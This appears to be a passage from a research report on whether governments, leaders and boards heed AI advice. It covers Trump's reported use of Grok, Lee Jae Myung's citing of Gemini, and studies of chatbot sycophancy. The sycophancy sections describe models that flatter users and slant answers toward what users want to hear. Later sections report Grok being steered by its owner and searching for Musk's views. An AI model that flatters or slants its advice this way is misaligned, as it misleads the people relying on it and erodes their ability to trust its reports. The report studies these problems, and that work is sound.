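AI should make it easier to tell the explanations apart, because it removes several practical obstacles. An AI forecaster needs no traders, prizes or gambling licence. It can also give reasons for its number, which some interviewees had found lacking in the crowd forecasts. Schwarz now runs FutureSearch, the AI forecasting company. If overhead was the main problem, we should soon see institutions use such forecasts widely and willingly keep the records that Hanson expects managers to resist.

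### Does competition punish refusal?

Econlib replied to Hanson that a company that impedes accurate forecasts should lose business to one that takes them seriously. If so, refusal could be common, but not for long. This is the main objection to the idea that institutions will ignore good AI advice.

How fast competition hurts an institution that refuses good advice depends on how much the advice is worth. Suppose good forecasts raise a company's profit margin by 1 percentage point, while luck makes any company's margin vary with a standard deviation of 10 points a year. The yearly gap between two rivals that differ only in their forecasts then has a standard deviation of about 14 points (10 × √2). The better forecaster's average lead would take about 800 years to reach two standard errors, or eight years when averaged across 100 such pairs.

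People in a big industry could learn within a decade that good forecasts raise profits, even though one chief executive could ignore them for a whole career and still retire rich. If the advice were worth 5 points instead of 1, the benefit would show after about 32 years in a comparison of two rivals and after a few months in a comparison of 100 pairs, so refusal would become much harder to sustain if AI's advantage grew.

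Yagudin and colleagues argue that if prediction markets had been highly useful, competition would have spread them, because employees who changed jobs would have taken the knowledge to other companies. The markets didn't spread, which suggests that their benefits were modest. We can't infer much from this about AI advice that is cheaper, more accurate or on more important matters.

Governments face weaker competition than companies, because a tax office has no rival that can take its customers. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, a Forethought paper about the US federal government, Vaintrob (2025) expects companies to adopt AI faster than agencies, partly because companies must adapt to survive. Within the government, the Department of Defense has the most direct rivals and seems to be the keenest buyer of AI. It accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, though it has historically made up a minority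 of federal IT spending.

### The adoption gap

Vaintrob argued that the American government was falling behind the private sector and that the gap would probably grow. Private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI. She attributed the gap to scarce technical staff, slow purchasing, old computer systems, legal requirements, and incentives much like those in the blame example. Agencies and their staff take a risk when they try something new and get little reward if it saves money or works better.

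Her main worry was that a government that couldn't keep up might fail to understand or regulate AI companies, or might do nothing for years and then adopt AI in a hurry after some conspicuous failure. By then the systems would be more powerful, the government would have less bargaining power with the companies selling them, and agencies would have less time for testing. She also warned that hasty adoption could let outsiders shape how government systems behave. She therefore wanted steady adoption to start early, though she acknowledged that the gap might not widen if AI progress stalled or AI became a top national priority.

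US federal agencies are adopting more AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts over 3,600 uses of AI that 41 agencies listed for 2025, up 69% from 2024 and about five times the roughly 700 listed for 2023. Some of the growth probably comes from clearer instructions about what to report. Nearly 60% of the uses with available information were still pilots or not yet deployed, and five large agencies accounted for more than half of the total.

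This is evidence against the view that the government will simply refuse AI, but it doesn't refute Vaintrob. Her claim was about the gap between agencies and companies, which a list of agencies' uses cannot measure. An entry on the list could be a chatbot for a few clerks or a system that handles millions of claims.

Brookings also interviewed current and former government technologists, whose accounts suggest that bosses matter a great deal. Several who had expanded a pilot project credited a supervisor who had explicitly given them room to experiment. White House orders under both Biden and Trump also gave them cover. In the blame example, a supportive boss lowers k. Brookings thinks the Trump administration may have made staff more hesitant by linking AI to job cuts, which gives them a reason to resist that is unrelated to mistakes.

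The rules on risky uses also give agencies that rely heavily on an AI a reason to describe it as only advisory. Since 2025, agencies have had to take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is the principal basis for certain decisions. Brookings matched entries across years and found 32 uses that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024 but not in 2025, including nine in law enforcement at the Department of Justice. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. That may well be true, but calling an AI advisory can be misleading when an official always follows its advice.

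Agencies also show signs of the haste that Vaintrob feared. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about how agencies were managing the risks.

### Routine work and decisions at the top

Nearly all of these figures concern routine work, such as streamlining back offices, processing benefits, supporting medical care and helping with law enforcement. Even the high-impact uses mostly affect how an agency deals with members of the public. A department could use AI in every office while its minister ignored every AI forecast, so growth in the number of uses is poor evidence that leaders are taking AI's advice.

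Institutions could easily adopt AI for routine work and still ignore its advice, because the gains from routine work are much easier to see. If an agency replaces 100 clerks with software, the saving appears in next year's budget. But if a minister drops a bad policy because an AI warned her about it, nobody sees the failure she avoided. Competition and budget pressure should therefore do much more to make institutions automate their work than to make leaders heed advice.

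Jan Kulveit and colleagues think this pressure will lead institutions to hand too much over to AI. Their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over that work, institutions need people less and have less reason to look after them. Institutions that hold back from using AI fall behind those that go ahead. Votes and consumer choices also have less influence as AI does more of the work and thinking that institutions depend on. The paper argues that all this can happen without any AI seizing power or any leader deciding to give it away.

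This argument, like Econlib's objection to Hanson, assumes that competition is strong enough to punish institutions that hold back. That assumption is more plausible for automation than for advice, since the savings from automation are larger and more visible. It is less plausible for institutions without close rivals, and the number of federal projects still in the pilot stage suggests that the American civil service has not yet gone very far with AI. Laws and voters could also slow the process, though Kulveit and colleagues worry that it weakens both.

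The argument also does not require leaders to accept correction. A government could let AI settle benefit claims without human review while the minister in charge ignores the AI's warning that the benefit fund will run out of money in March.

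## How have presidents, ministers and boards used AI advisers so far?

By late 2026 there were a few public accounts of presidents and prime ministers consulting chatbots, two of them detailed enough to examine closely.

### Donald Trump and Grok

In December 2025 Elon Musk, whose company makes the chatbot Grok, paid Donald Trump an unannounced visit in the Oval Office. *What Trump Has Built*, a TIME magazine profile (Cortellessa, 2026), reported that Trump had spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. He also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. At the time, Trump was ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats that he said were smuggling drugs.

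*How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the passage. Grok reportedly replied that Maduro was repressive and deeply unpopular, and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his downfall. American forces seized Maduro in January 2026, and people celebrated in the streets. Unnamed officials said Trump "came away thinking Grok was ingenious".

The account of Grok's answer comes from one unnamed official who was in the room. Nobody has published the conversation, so we don't know how Trump worded the question or what else Grok told him.

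No evidence shows that Grok's answer shaped the decision to capture Maduro, according to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?*. TIME's report does not indicate that Grok recommended the capture, according to *Înainte de a-l captura pe Maduro, Trump ar fi întrebat chatbotul Grok*, from the Romanian outlet Digi24. Some retellings went further, including a TechCrunch headline that said Grok "reportedly" encouraged Trump to do it.

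To show that Grok influenced him, we would need to know what Trump expected before he asked and what he would have done after a discouraging answer. He was already well into a campaign against Maduro's government. IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* (2026) lists a maritime blockade, a terrorist designation and the operation against drug cartels. Grok's answer may have reassured him, or he may have already decided and enjoyed hearing that the decision would be popular.

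Grok's success was also weak evidence that it was ingenious, because it is easy to predict that many people will celebrate the fall of a deeply unpopular ruler. Suppose Trump at first thought Grok was equally likely to be an excellent political analyst or a mediocre one. If an excellent analyst would make this correct prediction 95% of the time and a mediocre one 90%, the celebrations should have raised his confidence that Grok was excellent from 50% to about 51%. A forecast of who would be governing Venezuela a year later would have been a better test.

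Still, the episode suggests that powerful people can be willing to consult an AI. Trump apparently did so for hours and was impressed. But Grok's owner was in the room, which makes it partly a product demonstration, and nobody has reported that Grok told Trump he was wrong about anything.

### The request for Trump's chats

On 28 October 2026, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on two House committees, wrote to Trump about the report. Their letter, published by House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), asked whether he had been seeking Grok's advice on his official duties. If so, they wrote, the law required him to preserve his and his staff's prompts and the chatbot's answers. They said the same applied to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity.

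The letter begins by asking whether Trump consulted Grok at all, but later objects that he consulted it about Venezuela and did not consult Congress. It also warns that chatbots make mistakes, could expose secrets if used without proper security, and can be manipulated by their designers. As an example of manipulation, it cites Musk's changes to Grok before the chatbot praised Hitler in July 2025.

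The warning about manipulation would apply even if Grok had an excellent forecasting record. It could give a president 100 correct answers and still mislead them on a question in which its owner had a stake.

Raskin and Garcia asked for a closed-door briefing by 5 p.m. on 11 November. According to MeriTalk, they wanted it to cover contracts with AI companies, limits on entering classified information, and whether outsiders could see the chats. They also wanted a description of Trump's own chatbot use, including any use in front of people like Musk.

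A White House official told the news site Nextgov that the administration "preserves all required records in accordance with the law". This neither confirms nor denies that Trump consulted Grok. It may also commit the administration to less than it seems to, because the Justice Department issued an opinion in April declaring the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional. That opinion is being challenged in court, and no court has ruled that chatbot prompts fall under the Act.

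The deadline passed with no public report of a briefing. On 18 November the White House counsel, Will Scharf, effectively dismissed all Democratic requests for information for the rest of the year because Democrats were still in the minority. WFTV's *House Democrat targets Trump family and top officials* reports that he cited a position the Biden administration had taken in 2022.

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will be able to issue subpoenas when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). Raskin and Garcia are in line to chair their committees, but it is unclear how much they will care about Grok by then. On 18 November, Garcia sent more letters telling Trump's allies and relatives to keep their documents. KCLU's *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records*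 (2026) groups his targets under four subjects, none of which is AI.

If Hanson's argument about accountability is right, leaders will happily consult an AI in private but resist keeping a record of what it told them. The White House's conduct is consistent with that but is poor evidence for it, because Scharf turned down Democrats' requests on every subject and the Justice Department's opinion concerned presidential records in general.

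### Lee Jae Myung and Gemini

Trump's conversation with Grok became public through a leak. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, published his own chatbot's answers to win an argument.

Kim Ji-yong, the first chief of South Korea's new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency, attended a cabinet meeting on 20 October 2026. The heads of investigative bodies had customarily stayed away from cabinet. Opposition politicians complained that his presence would compromise the agency, which might one day have to investigate the president or his ministers.

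Lee responded the next day with a post on X that began "I asked Gemini", referring to Google's chatbot. The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* describes the answers he posted. According to those answers, excluding the heads of the new agency and the Prosecution Service would contradict the Government Organization Act, which places both bodies under the president's authority.

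Lee's opponents then asked Gemini too. Kim Jae-won, a senior member of the opposition People Power Party, said its answer warned that attendance could make the agency look less independent. His colleague Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary hearing that, according to Gemini, regular attendance was inappropriate. Na Kyung-won, another party lawmaker, shared a similar answer and accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". The party's leader, Jang Dong-hyeok, asked about Lee's corruption trials, which stopped when he took office, and reported Gemini's answer that they should of course resume.

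Most of these answers from Gemini are compatible. Lee asked about legal authority, and Kim Jae-won asked about public confidence. An agency can be legally under the president's authority and still look less independent when its chief sits in his cabinet. Gemini's answer to Yoon comes closest to contradicting its answer to Lee, but even that could be a view about what is wise rather than what is legal.

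Lee's answer also may not have settled the dispute, even if Gemini stated the law correctly. A law that lets a president supervise an agency doesn't obviously require him to invite its chief to cabinet meetings, since he could supervise it in other ways.

Lee defended himself on 22 October in remarks carried by OhmyNews. He wrote that he already knew the answer and had quoted Gemini to make his critics feel how far their claim departed from elementary logic and fact. He argued that giving up supervision of the agency would be grounds for impeachment, and asked whether his critics would rather he supervised it behind closed doors. His spokesman, Sung Ki-hong, said that Lee had only checked facts about the law and had not asked an AI how to govern.

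The timing supports Sung, because Lee had been calling for these chiefs to attend since January, nine months before the post. There is no sign that Gemini changed his mind. He used it as an authority that his critics would be embarrassed to contradict.

Citing AI didn't work very well for President Lee. His critics could get an answer that suited them better within minutes by asking a different question, and they mocked him for asking at all. Lee Jun-seok, a former leader of the small Reform Party, suggested replacing the president with Gemini. Shulman expects politicians to cite AI to deflect blame, but he imagines advisers whose reliability everybody accepts.

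### AI in cabinets and boardrooms

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, faced similar mockery in August 2025 for much milder conduct. He told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT.

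Kristersson could ignore his chatbots, which had no formal power. Of the leaders discussed here, he came closest to describing an attempt to have AI correct him, because he asked for the opposite view. But he named no decision that the chatbots had changed, and it is unclear whether he ever adopted an opposing view.

Some governments have gone further and given an AI a title or a seat. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026, providing analysis and technical advice. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and government companies. An advisory member cannot block decisions, so ministers can ignore its advice. Cabinets deliberate in private, so outsiders would struggle to learn whether the system had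 changed a decision.

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in October 2025 that an AI called SKAI had joined its board as a voting member. This gives SKAI more than an advisory role, but one vote rarely decides the outcome. On a board of eight human directors and one AI that decides by simple majority, the AI's vote would matter only when the humans split four to four. That would happen 27% of the time if each human voted by coin toss, but real directors agree far more often, so ties would be rarer. The humans can outvote SKAI, and the government, which owns the fund, can change the board. There seems to be no public example of SKAI's vote deciding a question.

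SKAI's votes could still be informative if the fund published them alongside those of the human directors. Outsiders could then count how often the humans overruled SKAI and see how those decisions turned out, which they can't do when an adviser's views are kept private.

Albania's Diella has the title of minister, but its powers are unclear. It began as an assistant on the government's website for public services. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as minister for public procurement and promised that it would gradually take over decisions on government contracts and make them free of corruption. However, the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running it, so he can presumably overrule it or have it changed. Reuters reported at the time that the government had given no details of human oversight. There seems to be no documented case of Diella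 changing a contract decision against the government's wishes.

If Diella worked as promised, it would constrain the ministers and officials who used to award the contracts. It would constrain Rama much less, because he is in charge of the system. A leader who hates being corrected could be enthusiastic about this arrangement, since it moves discretion from his subordinates to something he controls.

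### What executives say they would do

Company executives claim to be more open to correction by AI than any of these cases shows. The software company SAP paid for a survey, published in March 2025, of 300 senior executives at American companies with revenues of at least $1 billion. About 44% said they would let AI's insights override a decision they had already planned, and 38% said they would trust AI to make business decisions for them.

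The first figure is more relevant because it concerns changing one's mind. With 300 respondents, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, which matters less than two other problems. SAP sells AI to large companies and benefits if executives believe their rivals already listen to it. The question was also hypothetical, and executives who imagine being corrected by a machine probably picture a case where the machine is clearly right, nobody is watching, and they haven't already defended their decision to the board.

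Even if we take the 44% figure at face value, most of the executives did not say they would change a planned decision. We can't tell from the survey whether they were stubborn or just doubted that the AI available in early 2025 was good enough.

### The missing reversals

Leaders do consult AI, and some are keen on it. But there seems to be no documented case of a president, minister or chief executive publicly abandoning a plan because an AI advised against it.

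In the closest thing to a reversal in these sources, people corrected an AI rather than being corrected by one. The letter from Raskin and Garcia cites a CNN report about an American intelligence report, which claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military was preparing to intercept the ship when officials found that the intelligence report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Commanders may not have known that they were acting on a chatbot's advice.

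AI may have changed leaders' minds even though no cases are publicly known. The public would usually hear of such a reversal only if the leader had announced the original plan and then admitted dropping it because of an AI. Suppose AI has privately changed 100 important decisions. If leaders had announced the original plan in 10% of those cases, and would credit the AI in 5% of the announced ones, each reversal would have a 0.5% chance of becoming known. There would then be about a 61% chance that we would hear of none of the 100.

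The 5% is a guess, but leaders have good reason to keep quiet about AI's influence on their decisions. Critics attacked Kristersson and Lee merely for consulting a chatbot, and Lee's office quickly denied that it had influenced how he governed. A minister who reversed a tax plan because of an AI's forecast would be politically safer crediting her officials or new data.

Answers that support a leader are much more likely to become public. If Gemini had sided with the opposition, Lee would have had no reason to post its answer, and Trump's aides might have been slower to tell reporters about a forecast that had embarrassed him. The known cases are therefore weak evidence of how often, if ever, leaders heed unwelcome answers in private.

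If the Grok chats still exist and Congress gets them, they might eventually show what Trump asked, how he worded it, and whether he pushed back when he disliked an answer. They couldn't show whether he would have left Maduro alone if Grok had predicted riots.

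## Do leaders get AI that corrects them or AI that agrees with them?

A leader who dislikes being corrected can still use AI. She can choose one that agrees with her, word her questions so that it does, or get the company that makes it to change its answers. Measuring her openness to advice by how often she consults AI would therefore overstate it.

Leaders have long chosen human advisers who agree with them. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argue that vulnerable dictators hire mediocre but loyal subordinates, because competent ones are better at judging when treason would benefit them. *Advice and Competence* (2025) also models a leader who prefers advisers of limited competence. A chatbot is unlikely to join a coup, so dictators have one less reason to prefer an incompetent one, but they may still want one that agrees with them.

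### How training rewards agreement

Developers train chatbots partly by having people compare two answers to the same question, then making the model more likely to give answers like the preferred one. Researchers at the Brazilian university UNICAMP told Agência FAPESP, a research news service, that this training can lead a model to put agreement first. They found that the tendency varied considerably between models and that model size could not fully explain it.

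Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that whether an answer matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of whether raters preferred it. Raters also sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

Training on human ratings should reward flattery most where raters can't check the answer. Suppose raters compare a correct answer that contradicts the user with a wrong one that agrees. They choose the correct answer whenever they spot the mistake in the other, and otherwise choose the agreeable answer 80% of the time. If they spot 60% of mistakes, the correct answer wins 68% of comparisons (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2). If they spot only 20%, it wins 36%, so training rewards flattery. Strategic advice is very hard to check, so a president asking about a war might get more flattery than a clerk asking about a tax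 table.

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, within days of its release, because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

### What flattery does to decisions

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, compared how 11 AI models and people responded to the same requests for advice. People endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The models' rates were 38 to 55 percentage points higher, according to The Decoder, so even the least sycophantic model endorsed askers about twice as often as people did. When given disputes in which an online forum had judged the asker to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the asker 51% of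 the time.

The researchers then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. Those who got endorsement felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. When they wrote to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those whose AI had disapproved. Yet the people who got endorsement rated the AI's answers as better, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to want to use it again.

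In another of the experiments, people trusted the same advice less when the researchers said it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. The advice influenced people more if they thought their adviser was objective. That is worrying in the case of politicians, who may cite a chatbot because it seems neutral, as Lee Jae Myung did with Gemini.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the main evidence on the other side. Each of its 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as dividing money between savings and shares, estimating a tax bill, or rating a policy that would raise incomes but cause 10% inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without a chat, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

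The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for people's initial leanings than against them. But talking to it still moved people away from those leanings. The gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann had asked to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart, but even the more sycophantic chatbot didn't do that.

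This is probably because the chatbot's arguments were one-sided but some were new to the user. A minister who favours a tariff might hear five arguments for it and three against, but the arguments against could influence her more if her staff had only ever given her the other five.

These results can both hold because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that endorsed the user with one that disapproved, and did not include a group that got no advice. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical AI with no AI. A flattering adviser can therefore be worse than a critical one and still better than none. Whether a leader gains from using AI depends on what it replaces. A leader who uses it in place of a frank chief of staff may be worse off, even though Conlon and Schwardmann's participants gained.

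Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which also seems to conflict with the other study on what users want. But the ordinary chatbot was already agreeable, so both results may hold if people prefer some validation to disapproval but don't want ever more of it.

The participants also had different stakes in the question. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had only just read about each decision, while Cheng and colleagues' participants were defending something they had done. A president asking about an unfamiliar trade dispute is more like the first group, and a president asking about a war he started is more like the second. Ordinary chatbots may therefore correct leaders reasonably well on new questions and badly on policies the leaders have already defended in public.

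Sycophancy might also get worse over months of use. Dana Calacci, who studies AI's social effects at Pennsylvania State University, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to increase the longer people interact with a model. Conversations in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment averaged only three minutes.

People can notice that an AI is flattering them and still trust it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants judged the chatbots more sycophantic than the human advisers, but also more rational, trustworthy and convincing. Donations were about the same in all three groups, so a leader's praise for her chatbot is poor evidence that it affects what she does.

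### Why seeing through the flattery isn't enough

Egorov and Sonin's model in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (2026) gives a reason why a leader who knows that chatbots flatter could only partly correct for it.

A finance minister who wants a tax cut will feel better off if she thinks it is cheap, so an AI whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off she feels has an incentive to understate the cost.

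A toy version, much simpler than the paper's model, shows what follows. Let θ be the true cost, which only the AI knows, and w the cost the minister would like to hear. Let λ, between 0 and 1, be how much the AI's objective favours pleasing her over accuracy. If the AI chooses its message m to minimise (1 − λ)(m − θ)² + λ(m − w)², it will say

m = (1 − λ)θ + λw.

The AI's message blends the truth with what the user wants to hear. Suppose a tax cut would cost 100 billion, the minister hopes it will cost 40 billion, and the AI gives the truth and the hope equal weight (λ = 0.5). The AI then says 70 billion, and a naive minister who believes it is wrong by 30 billion. An equally naive opponent, who would like the cost to be 160 billion, hears 130 billion. The two now disagree by 60 billion, even though the AI had the correct figure. In Egorov and Sonin's model, naive users likewise mistake the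 AI's accommodation of their views for information, which polarises and radicalises them.

A sophisticated minister who knows w and λ can work backwards. She subtracts 20 billion from the AI's 70 billion, doubles the remaining 50 billion and gets 100 billion. If the message were perfectly precise, the flattery would do her no harm. But advice is usually vague or slightly wrong, so suppose it contains a random error ε. Her corrected estimate is then

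(m − λw) / (1 − λ) = θ + ε / (1 − λ).

She has removed the slant, but when λ is 0.5 she has also doubled the error, because the AI's message is as vague as an honest one but responds only half as much to the truth. If the error in a message is typically 10 billion, her corrected estimate will typically be off by 20 billion.

If her own estimates are also typically off by 10 billion, she should give an honest AI's estimate a weight of 0.5 and the flattering AI's corrected estimate only 0.2. She might then seem to have algorithm aversion when she is just giving the flattering AI's advice the lower weight it should have.

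In the full model, better-informed users get more informative and less slanted advice. The distortion matters most when people's hopes differ from their expectations. A minister who wants a tax cut but suspects it is unaffordable is therefore at more risk than one who is sure it will pay for itself. Unfortunately, the doubtful minister is also the one whom good advice might have persuaded. In the model, making users more sophisticated can also help them interpret the advice while making the advice itself worse.

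The paper proposes testing an AI, even when nobody knows the right answer, by varying the user's stated wishes and prior beliefs independently and seeing how its answers change. An auditor could ask about the tax cut as an optimistic supporter, a pessimistic supporter, an optimistic opponent and a pessimistic opponent.

The model doesn't include data on how large the slant is in real chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that the information in ordinary chatbots' advice usually outweighs the slant, at least for people without a strong commitment. But an AI can mislead without saying anything false. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a simulation by Kartik Chandra and colleagues in which even a perfectly rational user could become deluded after talking to a sycophantic chatbot. PPC Land reports that limiting the chatbot to true statements helped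 but didn't solve the problem, because it could still choose which truths to mention. Warning users that it might be sycophantic also helped only partly.

### Officials who follow the advice they like

An AI that never flatters can still confirm what a leader thinks if she follows it only when it agrees with her. Researchers call this selective adherence, and the best evidence on it comes from Dutch officials.

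Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in which people received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. The first, with 605 participants, found no sign that people follow an algorithm more than an expert when other evidence contradicts the prediction. The second, with 904, found that people were more likely to follow a prediction that fitted a stereotype about a social group, and about equally so whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

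The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants, who are much closer to the people this report is about, and found no selective adherence. It took place soon after a national scandal in which the Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result. Another possible explanation is that civil servants are less prone to selective adherence than the public.

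In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave a little over 100 Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Officers were more likely to trust and follow recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. Explaining the AI's reasoning had no detectable effect on trust, so explaining an unwelcome forecast to a minister might not do much to make the minister trust it.

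It can be rational to trust an AI more when it agrees with you. Suppose an officer is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right about 90% of the time. When they disagree, the AI is right only about 63% of the time. The officer should therefore trust the AI less when it contradicts her, but she should still follow its advice because it is more likely to be right than she is.

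A leader using a chatbot can reword her question and ask again, which these officials couldn't do. If each rewording has an independent 30% chance of producing an answer she likes, five attempts give her an 83% chance of at least one. She could then sincerely tell her cabinet that the AI supports her. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) describes a study that found a dozen models were "sensitive to steering" when answering questions about the 2024 American election.

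What users say about themselves can also change an AI's advice. In the Japanese voting experiment reported by Free Systems, changing a fictional voter's view on one policy moved the models' party recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing gender or region moved them by at most 7. Voters would mostly want this, since a recommended party should fit their values. But if a prime minister asks whether a rent freeze will reduce house building, the answer shouldn't depend on whether she has said she supports it. Andrew Hall, who wrote the post and is a paid adviser to Meta, thinks a good AI adviser should accept people's values and still tell them unwelcome facts.

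### Changes to Grok

An owner can change an AI's answers for all its users at once. Elon Musk's company xAI has made several well-documented changes to Grok, the chatbot that Donald Trump reportedly consulted.

In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot gets before each conversation) included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed this and said that an employee had added the instruction without approval and that the company had removed it.

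In June 2025, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in America had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this a "major fail", accused Grok of parroting the legacy media and said he was working on it. In early July, xAI published new instructions for Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Two days later, Grok was praising Hitler. The company then deleted the line about political incorrectness, but mainly blamed a separate update that had made Grok imitate extremist posts by users.

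xAI published the new instructions, so their existence is proven. Musk's promise and the timing make it reasonable to infer that xAI wrote them because of the answer about political violence, but this motive is not proven.

On 10 July, Grok named polarisation fuelled by misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The New York Times' *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025) reports that a new version then named low fertility rates, a long-standing worry of Musk's. The newspaper also asked successive versions a set of political questions and found that many answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy.

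Tests like these show that the answers changed but not always why. Kulp reports that models' associations between the 2024 candidates and certain traits also shifted over time, and such shifts can have many causes besides an owner's politics.

Musk says he wants Grok to seek the truth as far as possible, and he thinks AI models absorb a left-wing bias from the media and the internet. Some such bias is plausible, and correcting it would make Grok a better adviser. But it is worrying that Musk announces fixes to answers he dislikes without publishing any test of whether those answers were wrong.

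An AI may favor its owner's views without the owner asking it to. When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model had reasoned that it should align itself with the company, and changed the instructions to stop this. A president could get Musk's opinion from Grok this way without either of them intending it.

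### What governments allow AI to say

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires the language models federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The stated reason is that some models had sacrificed accuracy to ideology. One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as popes and America's founders, in pictures. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04 to implement the order. The memorandum adds requirements on transparency, documentation and unbiased outputs (Felt and Pan 2026, *Governance of AI*).

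An AI that met the truthfulness requirement would be more likely to correct a president. However, the order names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma, and the government is both the customer and the judge of whether a model is neutral. A company that wants federal contracts has a reason to avoid answers that the administration might call woke, even if they are accurate. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* points out that companies were already trying to make their models more neutral, so it is hard to establish whether they have changed any answers for this reason. The order also allows partisan judgements when a user prompts them, so an official can still get a partisan answer by asking for one.

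A politician can weaken the effect of an AI's corrections without changing the AI. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive when a short message had told people that it was biased against their party. So if a president calls an AI woke, his supporters and staff may take its unwelcome forecasts less seriously, even if the charge is unfair.

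China regulates content more directly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system or harms the country's image. They also require providers to make content more accurate. The government's stated aims include protecting national security and the public interest, and encouraging the technology's healthy development. Under a 2024 technical standard for testing compliance, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

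The declared purpose of these rules is to shape answers. An official who asks a chatbot that follows them which of the Communist Party's past policies did the most harm may get a refusal or the official line. The rules should affect a forecast of the oil price much less.

The Chinese measures apply to services offered to the public and exempt organisations that use AI only internally, so China's leaders could legally use a franker AI adviser than their citizens can. But its makers would have to build it separately or undo the training that made the public version compliant, and an engineer might hesitate to build a system that criticises the leadership. The American order covers the AI that agencies buy, not public chatbots, so it is more likely than the Chinese measures to affect what officials use at work.

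### Training against sycophancy

Developers reply that they are trying to make AI less sycophantic. OpenAI's published specification for its models' behavior includes an instruction not to be sycophantic, and Anthropic has similar guidance for Claude. OpenAI reported that on its own test, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6% with GPT-5 in August 2025. In a sample of real conversations, it found that sycophantic replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

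Many customers complained that GPT-5 was cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. It then made GPT-5 warmer and said that sycophancy hadn't increased in its tests. The complaints show that a company can upset customers by making its chatbot less agreeable, but they don't prove that people wanted flattery, because some of them were about tone or a sudden change to a familiar product.

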